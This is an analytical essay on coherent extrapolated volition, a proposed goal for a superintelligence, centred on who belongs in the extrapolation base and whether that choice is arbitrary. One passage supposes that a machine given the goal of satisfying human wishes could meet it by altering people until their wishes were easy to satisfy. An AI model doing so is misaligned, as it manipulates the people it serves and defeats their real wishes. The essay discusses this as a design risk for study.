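# Who counts in coherent extrapolated volition: the charge of arbitrariness and the reply that the extrapolation should decide

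## What coherent extrapolated volition is and what its designers must decide first

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the designers of such a machine should program it to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and were more who they wished to be. The machine should then act where people improved in this way would agree, rather than follow moral principles its designers had written into it.

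The proposal responds to the worry that designers in any age assume their own moral views are sound. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and more systematic statement of the idea, uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had programmed their values directly into a superintelligence, those values would have included glorious death in combat. Tarleton's (2010) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a report with the same main title as Yudkowsky's essay, calls CEV a meta-level approach because the designers program a method for discovering goals and leave the choice of moral theory open. Nobody has built such a system. Arbital treats it as a target for people already very confident that they can direct a superintelligence at complicated goals, and recommends something simpler for a first attempt.

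Yudkowsky writes of extrapolating the volition of "humankind", but a program needs an exact list of the minds to model. Someone must choose who is on that list before the extrapolation runs. Critics call this choice arbitrary. Defenders reply that any standard for correcting it is also arbitrary, so the extrapolation should decide who belongs.

### Fred and the two boxes

A person's *volition* is what they would want under specified better conditions, which may differ from what they now choose. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in A and asks for that box. His decision is for A, but his volition is for B, because he asked for A only to get the diamond. A friend who knows the diamond is in B and still gives him A has done what Fred said without helping him.

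*Extrapolation* means working out a volition by modelling the person with more knowledge, more thought and more self-knowledge. People do this constantly over short stretches. The forum LessWrong has a kitchen example: a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring lemonade because you expect your friend would ask for it if he could see the shelves. (Philosophers will recognise a relative of ideal-adviser theories, which tie a person's good to what a better-informed version of that person would recommend.)

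The case gets much harder when Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what Fred would want its code to look like. Fred would need years of schooling before he could answer. He would have to face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and the code he wrote might depend on which education he received. The present Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. Even so, some of his present wishes bear on the answer. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

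### The formula, phrase by phrase

Yudkowsky describes our CEV, in terms he calls poetic, as what we would want under four conditions: that we knew more, that we thought faster, that we "were more the people we wished we were", and that we had grown up farther together.

*Knew more* covers Fred's case, because he would predictably ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. *Thought faster* covers better reasoning from the same facts. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see, and prefer, a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to include thinking smarter.

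*Were more the people we wished we were* goes further, because it changes desires as well as beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and made up the explanation afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth of his people, but his wish to be free of hatred would outlast his belief in the myth and grow stronger over the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. The reason for discounting the hatred is that Fred himself already wishes to be rid of it. Philosophers who write about ideal advisers have seriously questioned whether such a wish is always enough to identify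 the "better" self.

The phrase *had grown up farther together* means that the model must include people's dealings with each other, because people change one another's minds and sometimes make one another kinder. The model can leave out influences that people would judge not worth following. Yudkowsky's example is the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

The rest of the formula sets out when the machine should act on what it finds. It acts where the extrapolation *converges*, and keeps people's options open where humanity's course depends on decisions they have yet to make. It acts where wishes *cohere*, and determining this requires a rule for adding them up. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* means that the machine first identifies which of Fred's desires he would want his volition to include, and then works out what that volition favours. *Interpreted as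 we wish that interpreted* allows for self-revision, in which the procedure rewrites its own rules or membership because the extrapolated volition favours the change.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolated wishes deserve more trust than others. Yudkowsky grades them by three quantities, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace with something more elegant:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. A model of you may show that you will want a banana tomorrow, or that you will not, or only that there is a 30 per cent chance that you will.
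- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you would refuse the banana when you had it and complain indignantly when you did not, no answer to the question of what you want will satisfy you.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would look obvious. At long distance you would find it blankly incomprehensible.

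All three weaken a wish, and they weaken a demand for action faster than a demand for restraint. Yudkowsky imagines far-future selves with an 80 per cent chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons no living person could follow. That may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. He argues that steering humanity into one narrow future takes far more influence than keeping it out of one, so the steering should require more agreement and firmer prediction. If spread and muddle grow too large, the machine must not guess. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it shuts down in an orderly way.

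The essay gives no equation for how much spread cancels how much agreement, or for the distance at which a "no" stops counting. Yudkowsky also doesn't want people to treat each other this way, because they extrapolate badly and like to meddle. If Fred has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer.

### What someone has to fix before anything runs

The *initial dynamic* is the first procedure the designers write for extrapolating and combining volitions. It may later replace itself, but it must already work before it can produce a replacement. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, adopts a list from an earlier paper by Baum of what designers cannot leave to the machine: whose views or interests it includes, how it identifies them, and how it combines them. For CEV these are the extrapolation base, the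 idealising conditions and the combining rule.

The *extrapolation base* is the set of beings whose volitions the machine extrapolates and combines. Choosing it includes choosing how much weight each being gets. Arbital's article sets the base as all humans now alive. In a comment on the article, a reader described five people who each want a different base. One wants equal weight for every living person, and another wants equal weight for every creature that the machine could plausibly extrapolate. A rich woman wants weight in proportion to present influence, an old-fashioned man wants all the dead included, and a mother of many children wants to include the people who would have lived in future generations. The reader doubted that any of these was a strong Schelling point, an option so conspicuous that people settle on it without negotiating.

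Designers must also decide what "knew more" and the other idealising conditions mean, how far to carry them, and in what order to apply them. They could keep changing these choices until they get a result they like. To limit this, Yudkowsky would let them try perhaps three versions if the first fails, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He would consider a team incompetent if it tried sixteen versions, which would give it four bits. The limit restricts how far designers can steer the result by trial and error, but not what they choose on the first attempt.

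The designers must also choose a rule for combining people's wishes. In Yudkowsky's sense, coherence rises with the number of people who agree and with how strong and settled their wishes are, so a strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, muddled one in 60 per cent. Within two days of writing this, he had come to think that the details might not belong in the initial dynamic at all, because a rule that demands compromise on everything is very hard to remove by compromise.

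A broad base does not protect its members if the rule for combining their views lets the cruellest of them control the outcome. Arbital had pointed to a scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which rival views bargain as in a parliament. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note crediting Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in it. In Bostrom's original version, if the bargaining fails, one participant drawn at random becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of participants sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and every other dictator would give it to everyone, the draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary participant. Ordinary participants would therefore do better to accept a bargain that left them with nothing, and the 1 per cent could demand the whole future in exchange for not creating hell.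 Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point.

### Having standing and being cared about

A being outside the base may still do well. *Standing* means having one's own volition or interests counted directly, and a being without standing depends on those who have it.

In a hypothetical case, a chimpanzee lives in a forest reserve, and the base consists of a hundred people but not the chimpanzee. Three of them love the animal and want to keep the reserve, each with a strength of 30. The other 97 mildly prefer a road through it, each with a strength of 0.5. If the rule adds strengths, the reserve wins by 90 to 48.5. But if longer reflection leads the three to care half as much, the road wins by 48.5 to 45, although the chimpanzee needs the forest as much as before. If the chimpanzee were also in the base, with a strength of 30, the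 reserve would still win by 75 to 48.5.

Arbital argues that most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence had met their needs, so a small group that minded strongly could prevent it. That is plausible as long as the gain stays small. Moret stresses that the animals' protection would still depend on how much the extrapolated people cared about them, and shows that this problem isn't specific to animals. If the machine extrapolated only the chief executive of the laboratory that built it, everyone else would count only as much as he cared about them after ideal reflection. He might care a great deal, but people would still object to having their safety depend on that.

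Giving a chimpanzee standing also has a drawback for people who care about animals. The chimpanzee's own extrapolated wishes would count, whatever they turned out to be, and Arbital warns that people might regret what animals' extrapolated wishes contained.

### Two charges and three meanings of "arbitrary"

One charge of arbitrariness concerns the base, meaning those whose volitions are extrapolated. CEV's recommendations depend on who is in the base, so the designers must choose it before CEV can recommend anything. They therefore have to act on their own view of who counts, even though CEV is meant to keep their views from ruling everyone else. Yudkowsky grants the factual part of this charge, that the designers are making a decision: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

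Defenders reply that the critic's remedy is arbitrary too. A critic who wants chimpanzees in the base, or extra weight for the wise, is asking the designers to adopt an *outside standard*, meaning a test of what is desirable, or of who should count, that they fix in advance instead of leaving it to the extrapolation. That standard is also somebody's own view, and other people reject it. Defenders argue that if the standard is sound, people who knew more and thought longer would arrive at it themselves, and that if they would not, the critic should not impose it on them.

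Both sides object that someone made a choice in advance without special authority. If that alone made a choice arbitrary, both objections would succeed and neither would favour one extrapolation base over another. "Arbitrary" has at least three meanings here, and they call for different answers.

A choice can be arbitrary because it was made for no reason. Designers who extrapolated the volition of only those people born on odd-numbered dates would face this complaint, and could answer it by giving a reason or changing the rule. The complaint does not apply to the choice of living humans, because CEV's defenders give several reasons for it, whether good or bad.

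A choice can also have a reason that others need not accept. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Dennis who believes fairness requires that Dennis own the world. The suggested remedy is to remove the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it, which rules out Dennis's claim. "All living humans" passes this test because it names no individual. But it does specify a species and a date, and someone speaking for chimpanzees or for people not yet born can ask why those should stay when "Dennis" was removed.

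Finally, a choice can be arbitrary because several options are equally good and one has to be picked. The program will need random seeds, the numbers that start its random processes, and Yudkowsky offers to roll thirteen six-sided dice for them. Some seed might favor a particular person, but nobody knows which seed, so nobody has grounds to complain about the dice. The extrapolation base is harder to treat this way, because anyone can see before the program runs that leaving chimpanzees out denies them a direct say and makes them dependent on the people who are included.

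## 2004: why standards from outside the extrapolation were called arbitrary

In June 2004 Yudkowsky announced his essay, then titled *Collective Volition*, in a notice that appeared as Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004). The finished essay ends with ten questions and his answers. Most of his case against outside standards is in his exchanges with Samantha Atkins, who asked whether the machine should follow the best people, and Christian Rovner, who asked whether there should be some rights that no vote could override.

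### Samantha Atkins and the rare few

Atkins suggested that the most desirable volition might belong to a rare individual or a small group, so a procedure combining everyone's wishes could miss it. She added that most people might come to share that vision once they were wise and smart enough.

Suppose one person in a million sees that a practice everyone else accepts is cruel. If the others would see it too after learning more and thinking longer, the extrapolation will reach that view from any of them, and the one person needs no extra weight. Yudkowsky replies along these lines that what people would decide when wise enough is exactly what the procedure is supposed to guess. But if the others would never come round, the designers have to choose between the one and the rest. His argument against favouring the one has four steps:

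1. To favour the most desirable volition, the machine needs some way of picking it out.
2. Judgments about what is desirable exist in human minds, and the machine has nowhere else to look. Atkins herself supplied the words "most desirable".
3. If the designers take their test from one mind or a few, that judgment governs everyone else, including people who reject it.
4. Nobody's judgment deserves that power in advance. The programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else.

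The machine should therefore take its direction from everyone's judgment, improved in the ways people themselves would wish.

Yudkowsky gives much the same answer to people who think most humans are too nasty to extrapolate. He says they must be comparing humans with something nicer, which a human mind imagined. Someone who wants the machine to extrapolate compassion but not hatred has already judged compassion to be better, and CEV would extrapolate that judgment as part of the person's wish to improve. This is a good answer to anyone who has that wish, but it doesn't show that most people do. Yudkowsky admits that perhaps only 20 per cent of humanity cares about niceness, in which case the rest might even vote to exclude that minority.

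### Why a wiser self cannot define wisdom

Atkins's phrase "wise enough" raises a problem about the order in which a program works things out. If Fred wants to learn what wisdom is by asking a wiser Fred, the machine needs a definition of "wiser" before it can model that Fred. If it defines wisdom as obedience to elders, it will produce an obedient Fred, who will probably say that wisdom is obedience. A Fred modeled on daring would likewise praise daring, so Fred can't learn from these answers which definition is right. Yudkowsky makes the point with a nonsense word, saying that you cannot ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier.

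Some notation, which is not his, makes the circularity easier to see. Let E(d) be Fred improved according to definition d of wisdom, and let W(s) be the definition of wisdom that a person s would give. Asking the wiser Fred means looking for a definition d such that d = W(E(d)). Obedience and daring may both satisfy this equation, which gives no reason to prefer either.

Yudkowsky avoids the circle by starting from the Fred who exists. The machine models a Fred who knows more and thinks faster, and asks him what wisdom is. It uses his answer, wisdom-1, to model an improved Fred, asks *him* for a definition, and gets wisdom-2. It keeps track of the growing distance from the present Fred and stops when the answers no longer change. In the notation, each new definition is W(E(d)) for the definition d before it, so every step uses something the machine already has. Yudkowsky compares this to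 climbing a mountain from its foothills. The self at the summit cannot reach down and lift the climber up. (Critics soon objected that "knew more" is itself an outside standard.)

The definition at which this process stops also satisfies d = W(E(d)), so iteration ends in a self-confirming answer too, and Fred's starting point helps to determine which one. Suppose the amount of caution a wise person shows is rated from 0 to 100, and each improved self is 1.5 times as far from 50 as the one before. Someone who starts at 48 goes to 47, then 45.5, then 43.25, and ends at 0. Someone who starts at 52 goes to 53, then 54.5, and ends at 100. Both are content with the result.

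*Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, a mailing-list message from August 2005, raised the similar possibility that superhumanly intelligent minds tend to settle into one of a few stable outlooks, and that a person's surroundings strongly affect which one they reach. In that case even the real Fred's starting point would not fix a single answer. Yudkowsky had already accepted that different satisfactory procedures might lead to different self-consistent end points, and this did not trouble him as long as humanity ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". But that condition is a standard that someone has to apply to the end points.

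The order-of-evaluation argument shows that a program cannot begin with an undefined "wiser". But Atkins could define the word, for example by telling the machine to start with people who have a long record of admitting their mistakes and to iterate from there. The steps would then be in a workable order, so Yudkowsky needs another reason to refuse.

### Taking over the world by proxy

Yudkowsky objects to the programmers defining "wise" and "kind" themselves. He allows that extrapolated humanity might decide to give wiser and kinder people more weight. He strongly dislikes this idea, which to him smacks of disenfranchisement, but a majority of extrapolated volitions would at least have decided what the words mean. He says that programmers who wrote in their own criteria and had the machine search for leaders who met them would be taking over the world by proxy.

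Whoever writes the test for choosing rulers has much of the power of someone who names them directly. A programmer will get monks by defining wisdom as detachment from worldly desire, or forecasters by defining it as accurate prediction. Letting the machine find people who consider themselves wise would be no better.

Yudkowsky then asks what happens if our best people are not good enough. The machine would have to extrapolate them further, and if extrapolation can improve even them, he asks, why not extrapolate everyone? His question assumes that extrapolating the rest of humanity would produce the same result or an equally good one, and Atkins had suggested that it might not.

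Anyone who makes the proxy charge also has to explain why programmers may write "all living humans" into the machine but not "the wise", since either would be their choice. Yudkowsky offers two imaginary cases in which people disagree about what the machine should do.

### Dennis and the al-Qaeda programmers

Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, would call CEV unfair. Someone who raises this objection on his behalf gains nothing if Dennis gets the world. They also cannot ask for the world for themselves, because Yudkowsky deletes advisers' names from their advice. Even a completely selfish adviser can then do no better than tell Yudkowsky to ignore claims like Dennis's. Yudkowsky also complains that he has not heard the objectors protest on their own behalf. If they proposed a concrete alternative, they would have to answer objections to it too.

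The case shows that a standard isn't arbitrary merely because somebody rejects it. Otherwise, Dennis could make any standard arbitrary, including CEV, by rejecting it. By the same reasoning, Atkins's idea of wisdom isn't arbitrary merely because many people may reject it. Deleting names doesn't change "follow the wisest" either, because it contains none. To exclude her proposal, Yudkowsky needs a stricter test than the one that excludes Dennis.

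He finds it in a question people used to ask him: what if al-Qaeda programmers build the machine? His first answer is that they would fail technically and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as well-meaning academics might fill it with tiny smiley faces. He then imagines al-Qaeda programmers who have solved the technical problems. They still want to reduce Israel and the United States to ash, but they fear that their own mistakes might ruin the future of Islam.

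One of them proposes a thought experiment in which an atheistic American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and asks what advice would stop even him from ruining that future. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says. Another points out that he would never take such advice, and someone worries that he might misread the book. They need advice general enough to rescue a person from fundamental errors he doesn't know he is making. They could persuade him to accept it by pointing out that he would want *them* to follow the same advice.

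Yudkowsky says he asks himself what advice he would give such terrorists, then follows it himself. Advice passes his test if each side would give it to the other, knowing that the other will apply it with all his present faults. "Let the wise decide" fails because each side would pick its own wise men. He thinks "Extrapolate everyone" passes. The terrorists cannot get him to include only Muslims, so they ask him to include the whole world. Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they also ask him to extrapolate to medium distance, which they believe is far enough for everybody to see the truth of Islam.

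Each side expects the extrapolation to prove it right, which helps keep them all in the agreement. Yudkowsky makes this point when he discusses letting someone inspect the predicted outcome before the machine acts. He would urge the terrorists to put safeguards on that inspection, because they might be tempted to meddle if they discovered that everyone ends up an atheist.

The test gives equally confident opponents a good reason not to write their own doctrines into the machine, but it applies only to people who already fear they are wrong. Yudkowsky sets aside every project run by a Dennis, and he says he doesn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. Bill Hibbard, who had his own proposal for safe AI, objected to the politics of this part of the essay in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He thought it told people to ignore political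 struggles over AI design without saying what to do instead. He predicted that the United States government would take over a small group's project once it succeeded.

Atkins could also say that the terrorists should extrapolate everyone because their judgment of wisdom is terrible, while hers is not. They would say the same about her, which ought to lower her confidence, but two people can be equally sure without having equally good reasons. The thought experiment also includes only human advisers, so nobody in it has a motive to complain if the advice leaves out other animals.

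### Christian Rovner and inalienable rights

Rovner was uneasy that an extrapolated majority could overrule a minority. Yudkowsky told him that his discomfort came from believing certain things to be wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. A Friendly AI (FAI), Yudkowsky's name for a machine with a good goal, would have to ask Rovner what those things are, because the right at stake "isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it". The majority might therefore win if most of extrapolated humanity did not recognise that right.

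Rovner rightly asked whether there were any steps in between, because he did not see how the conclusion followed. Suppose only one of ten witnesses saw which car ran the red light. The police can learn which car it was only from witnesses, but they don't take a vote. The machine must likewise consult human minds, but that does not show that the majority of them should decide.

Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him if he did not share it. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner had already chosen a system for everyone, in which individuals govern their own affairs. Rovner protested that libertarianism means *not* imposing your will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

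Yudkowsky started with a collective procedure because it can vote to become an individual one, while people who each control only their own affairs cannot vote for a collective one. If the change were possible only in the other direction, he would start with the individual procedure. This is a sensible way to keep options open, but a collective procedure can also do things that nobody can undo, and the fact that it could have voted to leave people alone does little for those it harms. Yudkowsky admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that permits coercion, and that his argument from caution does not excuse him.

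Yudkowsky expected the first successor to CEV to include a bill of rights, perhaps one that would bind humanity forever. He refused to write it himself because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also expected the majority to say afterwards that he should never have put those rights to a vote, so he did not think that a vote makes a right binding.

Yudkowsky allowed one safeguard from outside the procedure. The programmers could appoint a *Last Judge*, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to review the predicted outcome and either let the machine proceed or stop it. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The Last Judge would still need some idea of which outcomes are bad enough to stop. Yudkowsky also said there were things he would decline to help people get even if their extrapolated volitions agreed on them.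 He accepted outside standards that could only stop the machine, but objected to those detailed enough to choose its results.

### Source, authority and access

The claim that judgments about what is desirable exist only in human minds may be about a standard's *source* (what produced it), its *authority* (what makes it correct or binding), or *access* to it (how designers and their machine can find out what it is).

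A mathematical proof can come from a person without its soundness depending on what that person believes. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, and his proof would still be sound if he had changed his mind about it. A computer can check the proof, but only after somebody has put it into a form the computer can use. Ethics may differ from mathematics in many ways, but its human origin alone doesn't show that it does.

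Yudkowsky's point is true as a claim about where a standard comes from, but it proves very little. He himself says that there is a physical explanation for anything a person calls valuable, and that this "does not devalue" it. He had made a related point two years earlier, when Eugen Leitl told him that any self-improving AI he built would be his and nobody else's. In *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that helping to cause a machine to exist is different from putting a personal stamp on it. Another competent group might produce exactly the same result. If Yudkowsky can author CEV without making it his private preference, Atkins can do the same with a standard of wisdom.

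Yudkowsky (2008) insisted in *What I Think, If Not Why* that designers should not put their personal values into the machine. The economist Robin Hanson commented the same year that wanting an AI to follow a process that considers everyone's wishes is still Yudkowsky's own desire, and that many people would see the attempt as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into three equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all, even though both act on what they value. That is a good reply, but it treats fairness as a standard people can get right or wrong, and Atkins can say the same about wisdom. Yudkowsky has to compare the two standards on their merits to show that fairness belongs in the design and wisdom doesn't.

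The claim about authority would help CEV's defenders more. If a standard were correct only because extrapolated people endorsed it, nobody could use another standard to show that those people had made a mistake. But defenders would need to argue for this claim. Ideal-adviser theories give a similar account of one person's good, and a defender would still have to show that such an account also settles whose good counts. Yudkowsky doesn't hold the view consistently either. He says he can only take the answer he would give if he knew more and had grown up farther with everyone else, and "call it the right answer". Yet he also says that a CEV "has no moral authority", and that he need not change his opinions if it disagrees with him. If a CEV's output can be mistaken, then what is correct must depend on something other than that output.

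Yudkowsky's strongest point is that an engineer cannot install "the most desirable volition" without saying what "desirable" means. He wanted instead to give the machine a question of fact that it could answer approximately from evidence: what would people conclude after specified changes? Hibbard, who criticised much of the theory, granted that, unlike an earlier version, it did not rely on undefined words such as "valid" and "good".

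In the June message *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned against giving the machine the fixed goal of satisfying human wishes, because it could meet that goal by altering people until their wishes were easy to satisfy. He said it should instead treat its decisions, including those about its own code, as approximations to what extrapolated humankind would decide.

This shows that designers must turn any standard into something a machine can work with, and must use human judgment to do so, but not that they must draw on everyone's judgment equally. "Give more weight to people who admit their mistakes" is at least as easy to program as "were more the people we wished we were". A rule against creating minds in order to torture them would need definitions of minds and torture, which are hard to write, but CEV already requires the designers to define a person's better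 self.

Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation will find any moral argument that would persuade everyone who heard it with an open mind, although he doubts that one exists. That leaves Atkins's hardest case, in which a few people are right and the rest would never agree, however long they thought. Designers who sided with the few would be trusting their own unimproved judgment over the improved judgment of nearly everyone else. They should be very reluctant to do that unless they have reason to think the majority share a mistake that extrapolation preserves. For example, on the imaginary scale of caution, a million people who start at 48 will all end at 0, and their agreement is no better evidence than the answer of any one of them.

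## 2004: how the extrapolation was meant to revise its own membership and rules

Yudkowsky expected the programmers' initial dynamic to contain mistakes, and he wanted people's extrapolated volitions to correct them through self-revision, which he called "renormalization". The defenders' reply depends on this self-revision, because a choice the designers cannot avoid matters less if other people can later undo it.

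### How the first procedure replaces itself

The machine's main task is to find out what should take its place. In its narrowest form, the question is what procedure for extrapolating volitions people would want. In its broadest form, the machine has to write whatever piece of code humanity would want to run, and that code might not extrapolate anybody. Yudkowsky allows that people might choose a constitution, a legislative procedure or even a god. The process goes roughly like this:

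1. The programmers write an initial dynamic and tinker with it, perhaps for years. The machine may also make obvious improvements to it.
2. The machine models the people in the extrapolation base with more knowledge, more thought and the rest, and works out what replacement they would want.
3. It estimates how far they agree and how reliable its prediction is. If the answer is too chaotic, it stops or calls a programmer.
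4. If they agree enough, it writes the replacement and hands over to it. The replacement may have different rules, different members or both, and it may revise itself again.

None of this requires predicting any one person exactly. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition in a perfect extrapolation. He thinks that might be enough to write the successor.

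Suppose the programmers' list of living humans mistakenly leaves out people in comas. The people on the list would probably want them included once they noticed the omission, so the next version would include them. The machine could make this change before anyone complained, because it also predicts people's future regrets. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". If people would not want a machine to act on their extrapolated volitions at all, it replaces itself with something they do want or shuts down. Yudkowsky also expects extrapolation to matter less as people grow up. Once they are wise enough to choose what they would want on reflection, they can decide by direct vote.

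### What the programmers must supply

Yudkowsky admits that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". The machine cannot work out what humanity wants until it has a procedure precise enough to run and good enough to answer extremely complex questions. The programmers must therefore supply a *satisfactory* definition of volition, which the machine uses to find the best one. He compares this to writing an artificial intelligence just clever enough to improve its own code.

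The comparison leaves out how anyone would recognise an improvement. If a program rewrites how it sorts a list, anybody can time the old and new versions on the same list. No such test exists for a new definition of volition. A person can judge it by the old definition, which may be wrong, or by some other standard, which comes from outside the extrapolation.

People often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if the machine could not model people without simulating them so finely that the models became people themselves. He would require models that are not sentient, meaning that they have no experiences of their own. But he worries that this requirement could prevent the extrapolation from starting, or stop the machine from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are sentient. The programmers therefore need a working answer to that question before they can use the extrapolation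 to find a better one.

Yudkowsky tries to keep such commitments few. He separates the initial dynamic, which is meant to determine what people want, from a "Nice Place to Live", a world people might choose to inhabit. His ideas for such a world include a small set of background rules that anybody could learn, in place of the present rule that people age, weaken and die. But he would leave these ideas out of the initial dynamic because they are guesses, they add complexity, and people might prefer to live somewhere else. They would also be harder to remove later than to add.

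### Chimpanzees, infants and the one-way hatch

Yudkowsky discusses membership when answering people who asked why the machine should not simply give every individual their own wish. He asks how they would define an individual. With a collective procedure, he says, the programmers can start from the billions of humans alive today and let "the majority volition choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees" in the next round of revision. He does not say what citizenship includes, but he probably means standing, since he is discussing who counts as an individual.

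Chimpanzees would have no vote in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that humans now treat them very badly, and he lists keeping them in cages among practices people may one day see as they now see slavery. If this is a mistake, he expects extrapolated humans to discover it.

Yudkowsky told Rovner that a collective procedure can vote to become an individual one but not the reverse, and he calls this move a one-way hatch. The same argument applies to membership. Under an individual procedure, the programmers have to decide who counts as a person and what happens when two people's wishes conflict. No one's volition can change these rules, so a mistake in them would be permanent.

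People who control only their own affairs could still agree to pool their power, but they could not bind anyone who refused to join, or admit a being that the rules did not cover. A designer could also choose something in between. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a later post criticising the bargaining version of the proposal, suggests giving each individual meaningful influence over whether the machine adopts preferences that refer to her. That would limit what a majority could do to someone without ending collective decisions. But the designers would have chosen this protection in advance, and they would still have to define who counts as an individual.

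Infants are Yudkowsky's main example of what could go wrong with an individual procedure. A six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult. That plan exists in the child's genes and the parents' minds. If the machine extrapolated only what was in the infant's mind, it might produce a "super-infant", a greatly enlarged mind that had never developed human social and moral feelings. The parents' wishes would count only if the infant's own extrapolated volition gave them weight. Some people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise lack the wishes that would lead the machine to do what others would consider rescuing them.

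Yudkowsky thinks that diverting infants in this way would be following philosophy off a cliff, but he is not certain. A civilisation of the thirty-second century might say that super-infants should go their own way. Or humankind might list the kinds of mind that may choose their own development and require everyone else to grow into one of them first, as a six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old. He would let the majority decide. He says that if he was wrong to give the majority that power, it will correct his folly "with no harm done".

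The example is a good objection to the idea that respecting every mind separately requires no prior moral choices, but it gives less support to leaving chimpanzees out. Infants are already in the base of living humans, and most have parents in it who love them and want them to grow up, whereas a chimpanzee's parents have no vote. The majority might look after both infants and chimpanzees, but it has much stronger reasons to look after its own children.

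### Whether to start wide or narrow

If designers should start where mistakes are easiest to correct, they need to know whether members are easier to add or to remove. Arbital argues against including all mammals at the start because that could make an error permanent. Extrapolated humans can add mammals later if humans ought to give them a vote, and if extrapolated humans would decline, Arbital says, adding them "wasn't right".

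New members are harder to remove than to admit because they can vote on their own removal. If a base of 100 people decides by simple majority, 51 of them can vote to admit 60 chimpanzees. Removing the chimpanzees then takes 81 of 160 votes, and if their extrapolated volitions all favour staying, all 81 must come from the 100 people. Designers worried about an irreversible mistake therefore have a reason to start with the smaller group.

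The same reasoning also supports groups much smaller than humanity. Arbital concedes that its first arguments against including mammals would equally support extrapolating only the project's contributors, since they could add everybody else if they decided on reflection that they should. Its case against extrapolating only the contributors relies on a further argument about fairness and political support. Without that argument, the reasoning would also support a base containing only Dennis, the man who wants to own the world. That base would be the easiest to enlarge, because only Dennis would have to agree.

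Dennis could enlarge the base but probably wouldn't. Designers also have to ask whether a group that has made a mistake is likely to correct it, and here a wide base may be better. Suppose that only 40 of the 100 people favour including the chimpanzees. If the chimpanzees start outside, they stay outside by 60 votes to 40. If they start inside and vote to stay, they remain by 100 to 60. The people have the same opinions in both cases, and both groups would say that they had chosen their own membership. (The conditions under which a starting group settles its own membership can be worked out more exactly.)

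The one-way argument therefore favours a narrow base if designers consider only how many votes a change needs, and a wider one if they worry that the people inside will neglect those outside. It gives no specific reason to choose all living humans. Yudkowsky includes them all because he thinks programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anybody else, a judgement about fairness that he makes before anyone has been extrapolated.

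### Three limits that Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky concedes that different initial dynamics, or starting procedures, may lead to different stable end points. He suggests that the machine might survey the possible starting and final procedures and extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, in case one obviously stood out. By "humane" he means what humans wish they were. But the machine would need a procedure for the survey and a way to decide which philosophers were humane, so a different starting procedure might produce a different verdict.

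He also concedes that self-revision can make the base smaller, if the 80 per cent who might not care about niceness vote to exclude the other 20. The 80 per cent would be too selfish to vote themselves into hell, but they might pass a rule letting anyone with computing power use it however they like, even to create innocent minds and torture them. The rule would not harm the majority, and its victims would not yet exist when the vote took place. If the majority ensured that the other 20 per cent grew up selfish too, instead of excluding them, nobody would be left to object.

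Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to write a rule against it, because an extra rule would make the procedure more complicated and more prone to error, and might exclude something that made more sense than the programmers realised. He says that if they were going to adjust CEV until it gave the right result, they might as well abandon it. He guesses that most people do want to be better than they are, but calls his evidence for this worthless.

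The last concession is that a rule requiring compromise can block its own repeal. If any change needs 90 per cent support, and 85 per cent of people come to think that 60 per cent should be enough, they still cannot lower the requirement. The programmers' first guess about how people should compromise could therefore survive even though a large majority wanted to replace it. The same rule could also keep chimpanzees out when 85 per cent of extrapolated humans wanted them in.

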